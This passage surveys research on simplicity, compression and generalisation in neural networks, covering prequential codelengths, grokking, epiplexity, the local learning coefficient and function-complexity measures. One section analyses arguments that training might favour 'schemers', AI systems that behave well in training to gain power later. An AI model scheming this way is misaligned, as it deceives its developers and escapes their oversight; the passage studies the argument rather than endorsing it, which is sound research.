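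Prequential codes can use many bits early on, because a large network trained on only a few examples can make overconfident mistakes. One CIFAR10 network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its total code length took 5,000 examples to catch up. Switching between models during transmission reduces the number of extra bits.

Blier and Ollivier also used codelengths to reinterpret the experiments on random labels. A counting argument shows that, with near certainty, no code can shorten random labels by more than a few bits. A network that fits such labels perfectly has therefore only stored them in its weights.

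They interpreted the excess of the prequential codelength over the final network's loss as the information in the trained weights. This interpretation was informal, since the message encodes only labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make it precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They subtract the final training loss from the prequential codelength and call the difference the regret. If training were repeated with the same inputs and fresh labels from the same source, some final weights would come up more often than others, and an efficient code would give them shorter codewords. If training always ended at the same weights, their codelength would be zero. For training without randomness, they prove that the expected regret is at least the average codelength of the trained weights under this code. A bits-back version of the result covers training with randomness.

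The proof requires the trained network to assign the training labels a probability at least as high as their conditional probability given only the inputs and the final weights. This condition fails when the network underfits. It also fails under strong memorisation, when the weights almost determine the labels, a case where people particularly want to measure complexity. Nobody can check the condition directly for a deep network.

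In experiments with 540 networks on CIFAR10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in error rate. An estimate of the information in the weights about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Results for 99 networks on CIFAR100 were similar, apart from three badly underfitted networks whose regret was negative and so couldn't be a description length.

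These correlations are less impressive than they look. In a prequential code, the code length of each block is the loss of a network that hasn't trained on it, which is a test loss. Subtracting the final training loss gives something close to a generalisation gap averaged over growing training sets, so a strong correlation with the final gap should be expected. The networks also differed in depth, and Yang and colleagues did not compute correlations within groups that differ in a single hyperparameter. They also derive bounds on the test error, but the bounds include the code length needed to specify which examples were in the training set, which is so large that they always allow a mistake on every test example.

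The 2018 finding that deep networks can compress their labels, and that prequential codes show this best, still holds. The newer work clarifies what we can learn about the weights from the codelength, but it doesn't explain why some networks learn from few examples.

### Learning as compression

If training behaved like a search for the shortest two-part message, description lengths would predict which feature a network uses. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to classify each digit as less than 5 or at least 5. Each image also had a colour. In some experiments it also had a watermark, which was a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along one edge.

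In the first experiment, the digit's shape always predicted the right label, while its colour did so 75% of the time but was much easier to learn. As in the invented example with 10-bit and 200-bit features, a two-part learner should use colour when it has little data and shape when it has more.

In the second experiment, shape was instead the simpler but less accurate cue. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right at most 85% of the time. The images came from two groups in which the colours had opposite meanings, and the watermark showed which group an image belonged to. A network could predict every label by combining watermark and colour, but only after memorising 100 watermark patterns. A two-part learner should rely on shape for medium-sized datasets and switch to watermark and colour for large ones, so more data would make the network worse at recognising digits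 without watermarks.

To predict the switches, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each feature. They trained networks on datasets in which they had shuffled everything except that feature, then measured the area between the loss curve on new data and the curve's final level. This area is the prequential estimate that subtracts the loss on new data. They included partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough idea of a digit's shape takes fewer bits to describe than an exact one. They then trained new networks on the unshuffled data and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. The feature whose shuffling reduced accuracy the most was the one the network relied on most.

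Across all settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. When the colour signal was noisier, networks switched away from colour at smaller dataset sizes, as the theory predicts. The networks switched more gradually than an ideal two-part learner, which would drop one feature completely at the crossover. Near that point, a network can use both features.

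The predictions came from networks trained on one feature at a time, so the test isn't circular. But it measures a feature's complexity by the number of examples the same kind of network needs to learn it. The result therefore shows that learning curves for separate features predict how those features compete, which is weaker than showing that networks prefer short programs. The networks had only two hidden layers. The features were also separate by design, whereas features of ordinary photographs overlap, and several may each predict part of the label.

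### Compressed size during grokking

In grokking, a network quickly fits its training data but does badly on new examples, then suddenly starts to predict them correctly after much more training. The training loss barely changes during the delay, so researchers need another measure to track what is happening. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) uses the compressed size of the weights.

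In one experiment, small transformers were trained on arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Each operation has 12,769 possible equations, and the networks saw 20% or 30% of them. Storing the answers to 20% of the addition equations as a list takes about 17,400 bits, while a rule for addition covers every equation.

Ordinary compression hardly reveals the difference. Most of the detail in a network's weights is random, left over from the starting values and the training process, and random detail doesn't compress. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the weight files directly, the sizes stayed almost flat throughout training. They therefore removed detail first, by rounding the numbers and replacing each table of weights with one of lower rank, meaning one built from fewer independent patterns of rows and columns. They searched for the smallest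 compressed file that kept the network's loss within a fixed tolerance of the original. This made the files 30 to 40 times smaller.

With this method, the compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell when they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties and noise that discourage complicated weights) kept a large compressed size and never generalised. The same rise and fall appeared at several tolerances. A cruder version that only rounded the weights did not show this pattern for some networks trained with weight decay.

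The main results come from networks trained with a penalty that favours tables of low effective rank. The compression method also exploits low rank, so the penalty may account for part of the fall in complexity. It can't easily account for the earlier rise, because it was applied from the start. DeMoss and colleagues propose that the change in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking. Their measurements show that the change and grokking happen together in these tasks, but a network might instead become compressible because it has found the general rule. None of the networks became compressible enough for a compression bound to give a useful limit on its error.

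### Separating structure from randomness

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, yet there is nothing to learn from a page of coin tosses except that they are random. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity to measure only the learnable part. Take all programs that assign probabilities to the data and finish within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

length of P + average of log2 (1/P(X))

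where X is the dataset. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

A sequence of fair coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a short program can assign every string the same probability. A repeating pattern such as 010101 has little of either. English text has a lot of both, because a program that predicts text well is long and still mispredicts some words.

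The time limit matters for data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed, say 100 bits, into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is little more than 100 bits, because the generator and the seed are enough to print it. An observer without the time to search for the seed can do no better than treat the million bits as random, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. A, B and C don't show this effect, because every rule for them runs almost instantly.

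Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the length of the best one. Their estimate that takes less compute is the prequential area above the final loss. This is a difference between two upper bounds, so it isn't a strict upper bound on the network's description length. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

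The other estimate, requential coding, describes the trained network explicitly. A student network learns from data that a teacher network generates. At each step, the sender only needs to transmit enough bits to correct the student's predictions to the teacher's. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so almost no bits are needed when the two already agree. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the prequential estimate. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly ranked the datasets in a similar order.

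For either estimate, the researchers fix a compute budget and look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description. A larger budget usually raises the epiplexity and lowers the time-bounded entropy, because a better predictor finds structure in what had looked like noise. Finzi and colleagues describe an exception, in which an observer with more computing power can simulate a process directly and no longer needs to learn its large-scale patterns.

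Experiments with cellular automata illustrate the measure. These are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to the colours of neighbouring cells. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the loss fell quickly to its final level, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, which means high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and steadily, which gave the highest epiplexity. All three rules are about equally short, and someone with unlimited time could compute every answer exactly. The differences therefore come from what the models could learn with limited computation.

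The order of the data also matters. Chess records were harder to predict when the final position came before the moves, but models learned more structure from them. Epiplexity measures how much a particular kind of observer can learn from a dataset, not whether what it learns will be useful for a given task.

### Which simplicity do arguments about goals mean?

Simplicity also appears in arguments about which goals advanced AI systems will develop. One argument concerns schemers, systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so the simplest of them is probably simpler than the goal the developers intended. If training favours simple algorithms, it may therefore favour schemers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains in *Scheming AIs* that such discussions are often vague about which kind of simplicity is involved and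 how training selects for it.

Carlsmith separates three meanings of simplicity. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when someone writes it out in a programming language. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the choice of language in the same way. Carlsmith is unsure whether the additive constant from changing languages is small enough to ignore here. Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He finds it more relevant because parameters are a limited resource in training, and a simpler algorithm leaves more of them for other uses. Trivial simplicity is just a high prior probability. If "simple" means "likely", the claim that training favours simple goals is true by definition and can't be used to predict which goals training will produce.

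The argument should also include only the extra bits needed to make an existing concept the system's goal, because a capable system needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, whatever its goal. Carlsmith estimates this number by supposing that a system has 2⁵⁰ concepts, so that a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, a negligible share of a network with a trillion. He concludes that schemers probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the advantage may be very small.

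Whether a 50-bit difference in description length matters depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion should make almost no difference. If each extra bit instead halves the probability that training finds an algorithm, 50 extra bits make the algorithm about 10¹⁵ times less likely to be found. An ideal two-part learner would choose the shorter of two equally accurate models even if the difference were a single bit.

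A codelength could settle the argument only if its language were fixed in advance and tied to the actual training process, so that nobody could choose a language that favours a particular goal. A prequential code nearly meets this requirement if the learner is the real network at the relevant stage of training. That network already has its concepts, so the codelength would measure only what it still has to learn.

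A prequential code also cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to identical behaviour in training. The training data are the same for both, so the code has the same length whichever goal the network learns. To compare the goals, researchers would need separate datasets in which the goals call for different behaviour, much as Marty and colleagues isolated colour and shape. Even then, they would be measuring how hard the behaviour in those datasets is to learn, and a network could learn that behaviour without acquiring the goal.

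Finally, someone would have to measure how strongly training favours the shorter of two descriptions that fit the data equally well. The digit experiments don't measure this, because their features differed in accuracy as well as length. One candidate measure is the share of all possible weights that produce each behaviour. The local learning coefficient measures something closely related, the volume of low-loss weights around a trained network.

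## The local learning coefficient

Measuring the share of all possible weights that produce a behaviour is hard, but researchers can study the weights close to the ones that training found. As with flat minima, the more the trained weights can move without raising the loss, the fewer bits it takes to describe them. The local learning coefficient (LLC) turns this idea into a number. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) bases it on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings give the same function.

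### Volume and tolerance

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss on new data, and take a ball of nearby weights in which the loss is never lower than at w*. V(ε) is the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Picking out this region takes log2(volume of the ball / V(ε)) bits. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. If m is 1, halving the tolerance costs λ extra bits.

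Two losses with two weights each show the difference, if both weights range from −1 to 1. For w1² + w2², the weights within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. For w1²·w2², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the region is a cross along the two axes. Its area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. (This loss arises when a network computes w1·w2·x and the right answer is always zero.)

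| Tolerance ε | Bits for w1² + w2² | Bits for w1²·w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.000001 | 20.3 | 7.0 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller requires 6.6 more bits for the first loss and less than 3 more for the second, although both have two parameters.

If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per weight, a weight contributes 1/2 to λ when its term is quadratic near the minimum, 1/4 when it is quartic, and 0 when it is constant. If the data fully determine all d of a model's parameters, λ = d/2 at every minimum. Curvature, which most sharpness measures are based on, then affects c but not λ.

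A smooth, reversible change of the weights stretches small volumes by a limited factor, so it can change c but not λ. The LLC therefore avoids the problem that Dinh and colleagues found with sharpness. The four networks that compute feature A in the section on norms have Hessian traces from 4 to 366, but all four have an LLC of 1/2, because the data constrain only the output for x1 = 1.

The LLC is a property of the weights, so two settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. A network that computes w1·w2²·x outputs zero at both (0, 1) and (1, 0). Near the first point the loss rises as w1², so the LLC is 1/2. Near the second it rises as w2⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. The LLC can also depend on the size of the ball around the point. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that a larger ball can't raise the coefficient, because a region takes the smallest value in it. For example, a ball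 around (0, 1) that reaches the line w2 = 0 has a coefficient of 1/4.

### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's theory links the coefficient to Bayesian learning. Average the probability of the training labels over the weights in the ball, then take minus the natural logarithm. This is the local free energy, a codelength in natural units, and for n examples

free energy ≈ n · (training loss at w*) + λ ln n

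plus smaller terms. Weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum fit n examples almost equally well. They fill a share of the ball of roughly n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that share is λ ln n.

The first term is −ℓ, where ℓ is the log-likelihood, so doubling the formula gives −2ℓ + 2λ ln n. If λ is half the number of parameters, this is BIC. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, in which case BIC penalises them too heavily.

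As with two-part codes, which of two solutions is better can depend on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50. The first has lower free energy up to about 43,000 examples, after which the second does. If two solutions fit equally well and one has a coefficient lower by 1, a Bayesian learner assigns it roughly n times the probability. Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n.

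### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near w* and measure how much higher their loss is:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*)

The probability of drawing weights w is proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²), where L is the training loss. The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second keeps the draws close to w*. The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/ln n. Lau and colleagues sample these weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small gradient step, pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise.

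The estimate depends on several sampler settings. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the sampler fail. A large γ outweighs the loss, while a small one may let the sampler move to weights with a lower loss than w*, which can produce a negative estimate. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses γ so that the draws cover the whole minimum but no neighbouring ones.

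For a loss that rises as a square in every direction, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact effect of these settings. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 only if nβμ is much larger than γ. Take the one-unit network from the section on norms, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At the weights (1, 1) the curvature is 4 and the formula gives 0.14. At (10, 0.1) the curvature is about 200 and it gives 0.48. The true coefficient is 1/2 at both, so the estimate can change under rescaling even though the LLC itself doesn't. With nβ = 4,600 and γ = 1, the formula gives almost exactly 0.5 for both.

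### Checks on the estimates

Miki Aoyagi derived exact coefficients for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no non-linear steps. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 such networks at random, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely matched the exact values. The estimates also matched when they used weights found by training. They had to tune the sampler for each range of sizes, and some runs failed. The coefficient tends to fall as layers are added to these networks, although the number of weights rises.

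Exact values of the local learning coefficient are rare for networks with non-linear steps. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for a class of small networks, because an earlier formula gave bounds far from some known values.

Lau and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates behave sensibly for ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy. Heavier weight decay also lowered the LLC. Most of the networks had a training loss near zero, so they couldn't be distinguished by loss alone. But Lau and colleagues changed only one setting at a time and didn't compare the LLC with other proxies for the generalisation gap, so their experiment doesn't show how well the LLC would perform in the large comparisons described earlier.

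### Compressibility

The picture of volume and bits suggests that a network with a lower LLC should be easier to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a version of this for two-part codes. They cover the distributions that a model can represent with a finite grid, and give shorter codewords to grid points that more of the weights come close to. A finer grid fits the data better but makes each point more expensive to name. The best spacing allows an error of about 1/n per example, and the total message is then longer than one that uses the true probabilities by

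λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. Here λ is the smallest coefficient among all the weights that produce the true distribution. The proof assumes independent examples, a finite set of outcomes and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. Language models trained on real text don't clearly satisfy these conditions.

Urdshals and colleagues use a less formal argument for quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. If a cell of the rounding grid must have no more volume than the low-loss region, the bits needed per weight are about

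(λ/d) · log2(1/ε)

for d weights and an allowed rise in loss of ε. Comparing volumes doesn't guarantee that the cell fits inside the region, since the two may have different shapes.

They tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved throughout training. In models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they reduced the number of values each weight could take until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more values per weight to stay within that limit. Linear fits to this relation had an R² of at least 0.98, after they excluded some checkpoints.

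The agreement with the theory is looser than that figure suggests. The formula predicts that the number of bits is linear in the LLC, but the reported linear fit is for the number of values, whose logarithm is the number of bits. The estimated coefficients were also only in the hundreds. For a coefficient of 500 and a billion weights, the formula gives half a bit per million weights, whereas rounding to even two values takes one bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for large networks look unrealistic. In most of the models, the LLC also rose steadily during training, and plots of compressibility against training time looked much the same as plots against the LLC. The correlation could therefore arise because both quantities grow with training.

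Other kinds of compression gave mixed results:

- **Factorisation.** Replacing weight tables with products of smaller tables mostly became harder as the LLC rose, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training.
- **Noise.** Random changes in proportion to each weight did more damage at a higher LLC, as expected. Changes of a fixed size showed no clear pattern, probably because the weights themselves changed size during training.
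- **Pruning.** The loss rose so unevenly as the researchers removed attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, that they didn't compare pruning with the LLC.

### Single components of a language model

Researchers can also hold most of a network fixed and estimate the coefficient of one part. Jesse Hoogland, director of Timaeus, which develops applications of singular learning theory, described such a study of small two-layer language models to Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Attention heads that had memorised more short phrases had higher coefficients. When his team measured the coefficients on computer code, those of two heads that had looked alike differed, and further analysis suggested that one of the heads specialised in syntax.

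Ji and colleagues ran a larger test on the billion-parameter Pythia model, at 154 points in training. The task was to predict closing brackets. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for this task by removing or altering parts of the model. They then compared each component's local geometry with the effect of removing it.

Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard settings moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its estimates described weights far from the trained ones. When they used a pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the loss had almost no effect on the samples. They instead restricted sampling to weights that nearly preserved the predictions. Within that region, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03%.

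The estimate also never leveled off as nβ grew, so it never reached the stable value that would be a true coefficient. When Ji and colleagues calculated it from the curvatures, a hundredfold increase in nβ raised it about sixteenfold, even at the upper end of their range. In practice, it counted the directions steeper than a threshold the researchers had chosen. Such a count can be useful, but it shows little of the higher-order flatness that distinguishes the LLC from older measures.

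At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more for the task, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. The relation can be weak because the LLC measures how tightly the data constrain a weight, which can differ from how much the weight contributes. For example, if a weight θ = 1 produces the output sθ, its LLC is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting θ to zero changes the output by s.

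Measuring parts separately can also miss interactions between them. Suppose a network with weights a = b = 1 outputs a + b − ab. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, so each has a coefficient of 0. Changing both by amounts u and v changes the output by −uv, so the squared error is u²v² and the joint coefficient is 1/2.

The main response to worries about the sampler is to compare only estimates made with the same settings. Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only for the same model at different points in training, and assume that any bias stays similar throughout. They couldn't use the recommended β because it made sampling unstable in these models. Even this limited use is slow, since one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor.

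### Gradient descent and other kinds of simplicity

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weights that fit the data. Gradient descent follows one path to one set of weights, and may stop before it reaches a minimum. Lau and colleagues accept that the preference for a low LLC is rigorously justified only for Bayesian learners, but suspect that it also applies to gradient descent. Hoogland described testing this as a large part of his group's work. The ResNet18 results are consistent with it, but they don't show that training favours a low LLC as strongly as the formula implies.

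Even if training favours solutions with a low LLC, they may not be simple in any other sense. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that it is circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC. Lau and colleagues agree, and built an example in which the function with the lower LLC is harder to describe. A model with one weight w between 0 and 1 outputs w⁸·f1 + (1 − w⁸)·f2, where f1 copies its input and f2 is a huge random table. The table has an LLC of 1/16 and the copying rule has an LLC of 1/2, so the model favours the table.

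The features A, B and C give a similar result in a model that adds up all 256 products of the bits, including the constant, where each product's coefficient is the cube of a weight. Each product needed to compute the feature contributes 1/2 to the LLC. Each of the others contributes 1/6, because the loss rises as the sixth power of its weight.

| How the bits are written | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
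| 0 and 1 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| −1 and +1 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 48 |

The LLC ranking of B and C depends on how the model's weights determine its coefficients. If each coefficient equals its weight rather than the weight's cube, all three features have an LLC of 128.

Lau and colleagues reply that such models are contrived because their weights only mix functions chosen in advance, whereas a real network's weights seem to work more like a program's source code. They conjecture that a low LLC might therefore go with a short program across many architectures. The most closely related evidence concerns memorisation. Hoogland told Filan that the coefficient also rose with the size of the task in a study of grokking, and with the number of separate parity rules a network had to learn.

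## Sensitivity, polynomial degree and the complexity of outputs

Two settings of a network's weights can give the same function but different LLCs. Measures that use only a function's inputs and outputs avoid this problem, because they are the same for any weights that give the same function. They also don't take the size of the network into account. In an example from *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

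### Measures for functions of bits

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Flipping x1 always changes A, so A has an average sensitivity of 1. Flipping any one of x2, x3 and x4 always changes B, so B has an average sensitivity of 3. When x5 to x8 are all 1, flipping any one of them changes C. If exactly one of them is 0, only flipping that bit changes C, and if more are 0, no single flip does. Of the 16 settings of these bits, one has a sensitivity of 4 and four have a sensitivity of 1, so C has an average sensitivity of 8/16, or 0.5.

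If we write the bits as +1 and −1, there is exactly one way to write any function of them as a sum of products of distinct bits, with coefficients. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and the degree is the number of bits in the longest product with a nonzero coefficient. The degree stays the same if we write the bits as 0 and 1, though the number of nonzero coefficients can change.

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of conditions joined by "or". Each condition joins bits, or their negations, by "and". Its length is the number of bits it mentions, counting repeats, which logicians call literals. A is just "x1", and C is "x5 and x6 and x7 and x8". B needs four conditions:

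(x2 and not x3 and not x4) or (not x2 and x3 and not x4) or (not x2 and not x3 and x4) or (x2 and x3 and x4)

Each condition must include all three bits, because a condition that left one out would hold for both values of that bit, and B is 1 for only one of them.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Degree | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Literals in the shortest DNF | 1 | 12 | 4 |

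C is the simplest of the three features by average sensitivity and the most complex by degree. The Fourier expansion explains why. If we write the outputs as +1 and −1 too, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, and

average sensitivity = sum over all products of (coefficient² × number of bits in the product)

Average sensitivity is therefore an average degree, weighted by the squared coefficients. For C, the constant term has 77% of the weight, because C is nearly always 0. Each of the other 15 products has only 1.6%, including the product of all four bits. That product determines the degree of C, even though its small coefficient means it barely affects the average. A feature that is 1 on exactly half the inputs has no constant term, so its average sensitivity is at least 1. A has an average sensitivity of exactly 1, so no such feature is simpler by this measure.

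A feature and its negation can have very different DNF lengths. For example, "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6) or (x7 and x8)" has 8 literals, but the shortest DNF for its negation has 64. A feature and its negation always have the same sensitivity and degree.

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how repetitive a function's outputs are when listed for every input in a fixed order. The method reads the list from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest that hasn't appeared before, so repetitive lists need few pieces. In counting order, for example, the outputs of C are fifteen 0s and a 1, repeated 16 times. This gives a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, but it depends on the order of the inputs. If the inputs were shuffled randomly, the outputs of A would look like coin tosses.

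### What random networks compute

Lempel-Ziv complexity has a surprisingly close connection to neural networks. Suppose we set all the weights of a network at random and record which function of the bits it computes. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that the probability P(f) of getting a function f has an upper limit that falls exponentially with its complexity K(f):

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

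where a and b are constants. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. They suggested that this helps explain why networks generalise, provided that real data also follow simple patterns. But they couldn't vary the strength of the preference much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found that increasing the spread of the random starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions in networks whose non-linear step is the smooth function tanh. With ReLU units, the spread makes almost no difference. They studied functions of 7 bits, which have 128 possible inputs, using networks with 10 layers of 40 units. They trained each network on 64 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64.

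When the target function was simple, networks with a starting spread of 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with a spread of 8. The networks with a spread of 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. As a baseline, Mingard and colleagues considered a learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and it did no better than chance.

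### The counting objection

Even if a random network is more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one, it may still compute a complex function most of the time, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

Suppose there are 2^K functions at each complexity K from 1 to 100. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the growing number of functions cancels their falling probability, and each level of complexity gets 1% of the total. If the preference for simplicity is slightly weaker, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a given function at level 10 is still 2⁸¹ times as likely as one at level 100. But level 100 as a whole is 512 times as likely as level 10.

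Mingard and colleagues found both situations in their networks. With a spread of 1, random networks were about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet random networks overwhelmingly produced complex functions. The objection is therefore correct about networks with a spread of 8, despite that large ratio.

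A flat distribution over complexity still doesn't favour simple functions as a group, so any preference for them has to come from the training data. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random training examples. For each level of complexity, the researchers multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the most accurate functions there would fit the data. This closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The calculation doesn't use the training algorithm, so the results are harder to attribute to a side effect of large weights on training.

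They also discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. Errors were lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further steadily increased the errors of the random learner but hardly affected those of networks with a spread of 1.

Nobody can list all possible photographs, so for MNIST and CIFAR10 Mingard and colleagues instead estimated how densely the boundaries between predicted labels are packed. A larger spread again went with more complex random functions and more test errors, but its disadvantage shrank when they corrupted some of the training labels. They couldn't repeat the full calculation at this scale. They also mean their explanation to cover only why large networks generalise at all, not why one well-tuned network does better than another.

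Mingard's 2025 Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, connects the same kind of preference to DNF length. It defines a simplified network with discrete weights in which every architecture corresponds to a DNF formula. The shortest DNF for a function then corresponds to the smallest weight norm that can produce it. Random networks of this type exponentially favour functions with short DNFs, and weight decay strengthens the preference. Weight decay can therefore be interpreted as a penalty on a function's complexity, but only for this type of network.

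### Effective degree

The degree of a function of thousands of pixel values is impractical to compute directly, because the number of possible products explodes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by examining the network along straight paths between pairs of data points. The path from image x2 to image x1 consists of the blends

α·x1 + (1 − α)·x2

as α goes from 0 to 1. Along the path, each output of the network is a function of one number, and a polynomial can approximate it.

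They build the polynomial from Chebyshev polynomials. With t = 2α − 1, these are T0 = 1, T1 = t, T2 = 2t² − 1 and so on, each following from the previous two by the rule T(k+1) = 2t·Tk − T(k−1). They are orthogonal, which roughly means that their shapes don't overlap, so small errors in the outputs don't cause large errors in the coefficients. If ck is the coefficient of Tk, then

effective degree = sum over k of k·|ck|

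averaged over many paths. If the output along a path is 0.5 + 0.4·T1 + 0.1·T3, the effective degree is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The ordinary degree is 3, and it would still be 3 if the last coefficient were a millionth. A normalised version divides by the sum of all the |ck|.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if a function is a polynomial and the data points vary continuously, the function has the same degree along a random path as it does overall, with probability 1. The theorem doesn't cover strings of bits, but we can calculate the effective degree of A, B and C by using their polynomials to fill in the values between strings. The effective degree is 0.25 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.13 for C. Average sensitivity ranks them in the same order. C is again the simplest because its value stays at or near 0 along most paths between random strings.

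Effective degree outperformed sharpness and the parameter norm in the first section's comparisons. The gap was a difference in accuracy, so overconfidence alone can't explain the result, as it might for the function norm. The comparison was limited because the 27 configurations differed only in batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and because the researchers reported the best result from several versions of their measure, although they also chose the best step size for sharpness.

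Effective degree also tracks grokking. In a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, the degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where the loss on new examples dropped, and then fell. This resembles the rise and fall in compressed size in the earlier study of grokking. The parameter norm rose throughout, and the sharpness measures either fell early or fluctuated.

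### Effective degree as a training penalty

The coefficients come from a least-squares fit, so one can calculate how they change with the network's weights. This lets Zhang and colleagues add a multiple of the effective degree to the training loss. To save time, they use only four points per path and polynomials of degree 3 in most experiments. For classifiers, they also replace the outputs at the two ends of each path with the correct labels.

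| Model and test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR10 | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| The same, with a stronger training recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIP, average of five altered versions of ImageNet | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| BERT (a language model), recognising whether one sentence implies another | 70.3% | 71.1% |

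On CIFAR10, sharpness-aware minimisation and its adaptive version each reached only 87.9%. A penalty on how fast the outputs change reached 87.8%, no better than ordinary training, so penalising sharp bends in the outputs helped more. Accuracy was still 90.0% without correct labels at the ends of the paths, so those labels explain only part of the gain. The improvements for BERT are small compared with the variation between runs. With the penalty on sharp bends, agents trained to play four video games also did better on new levels or learned faster. Training takes up to twice as long because the network must also process the blended images.

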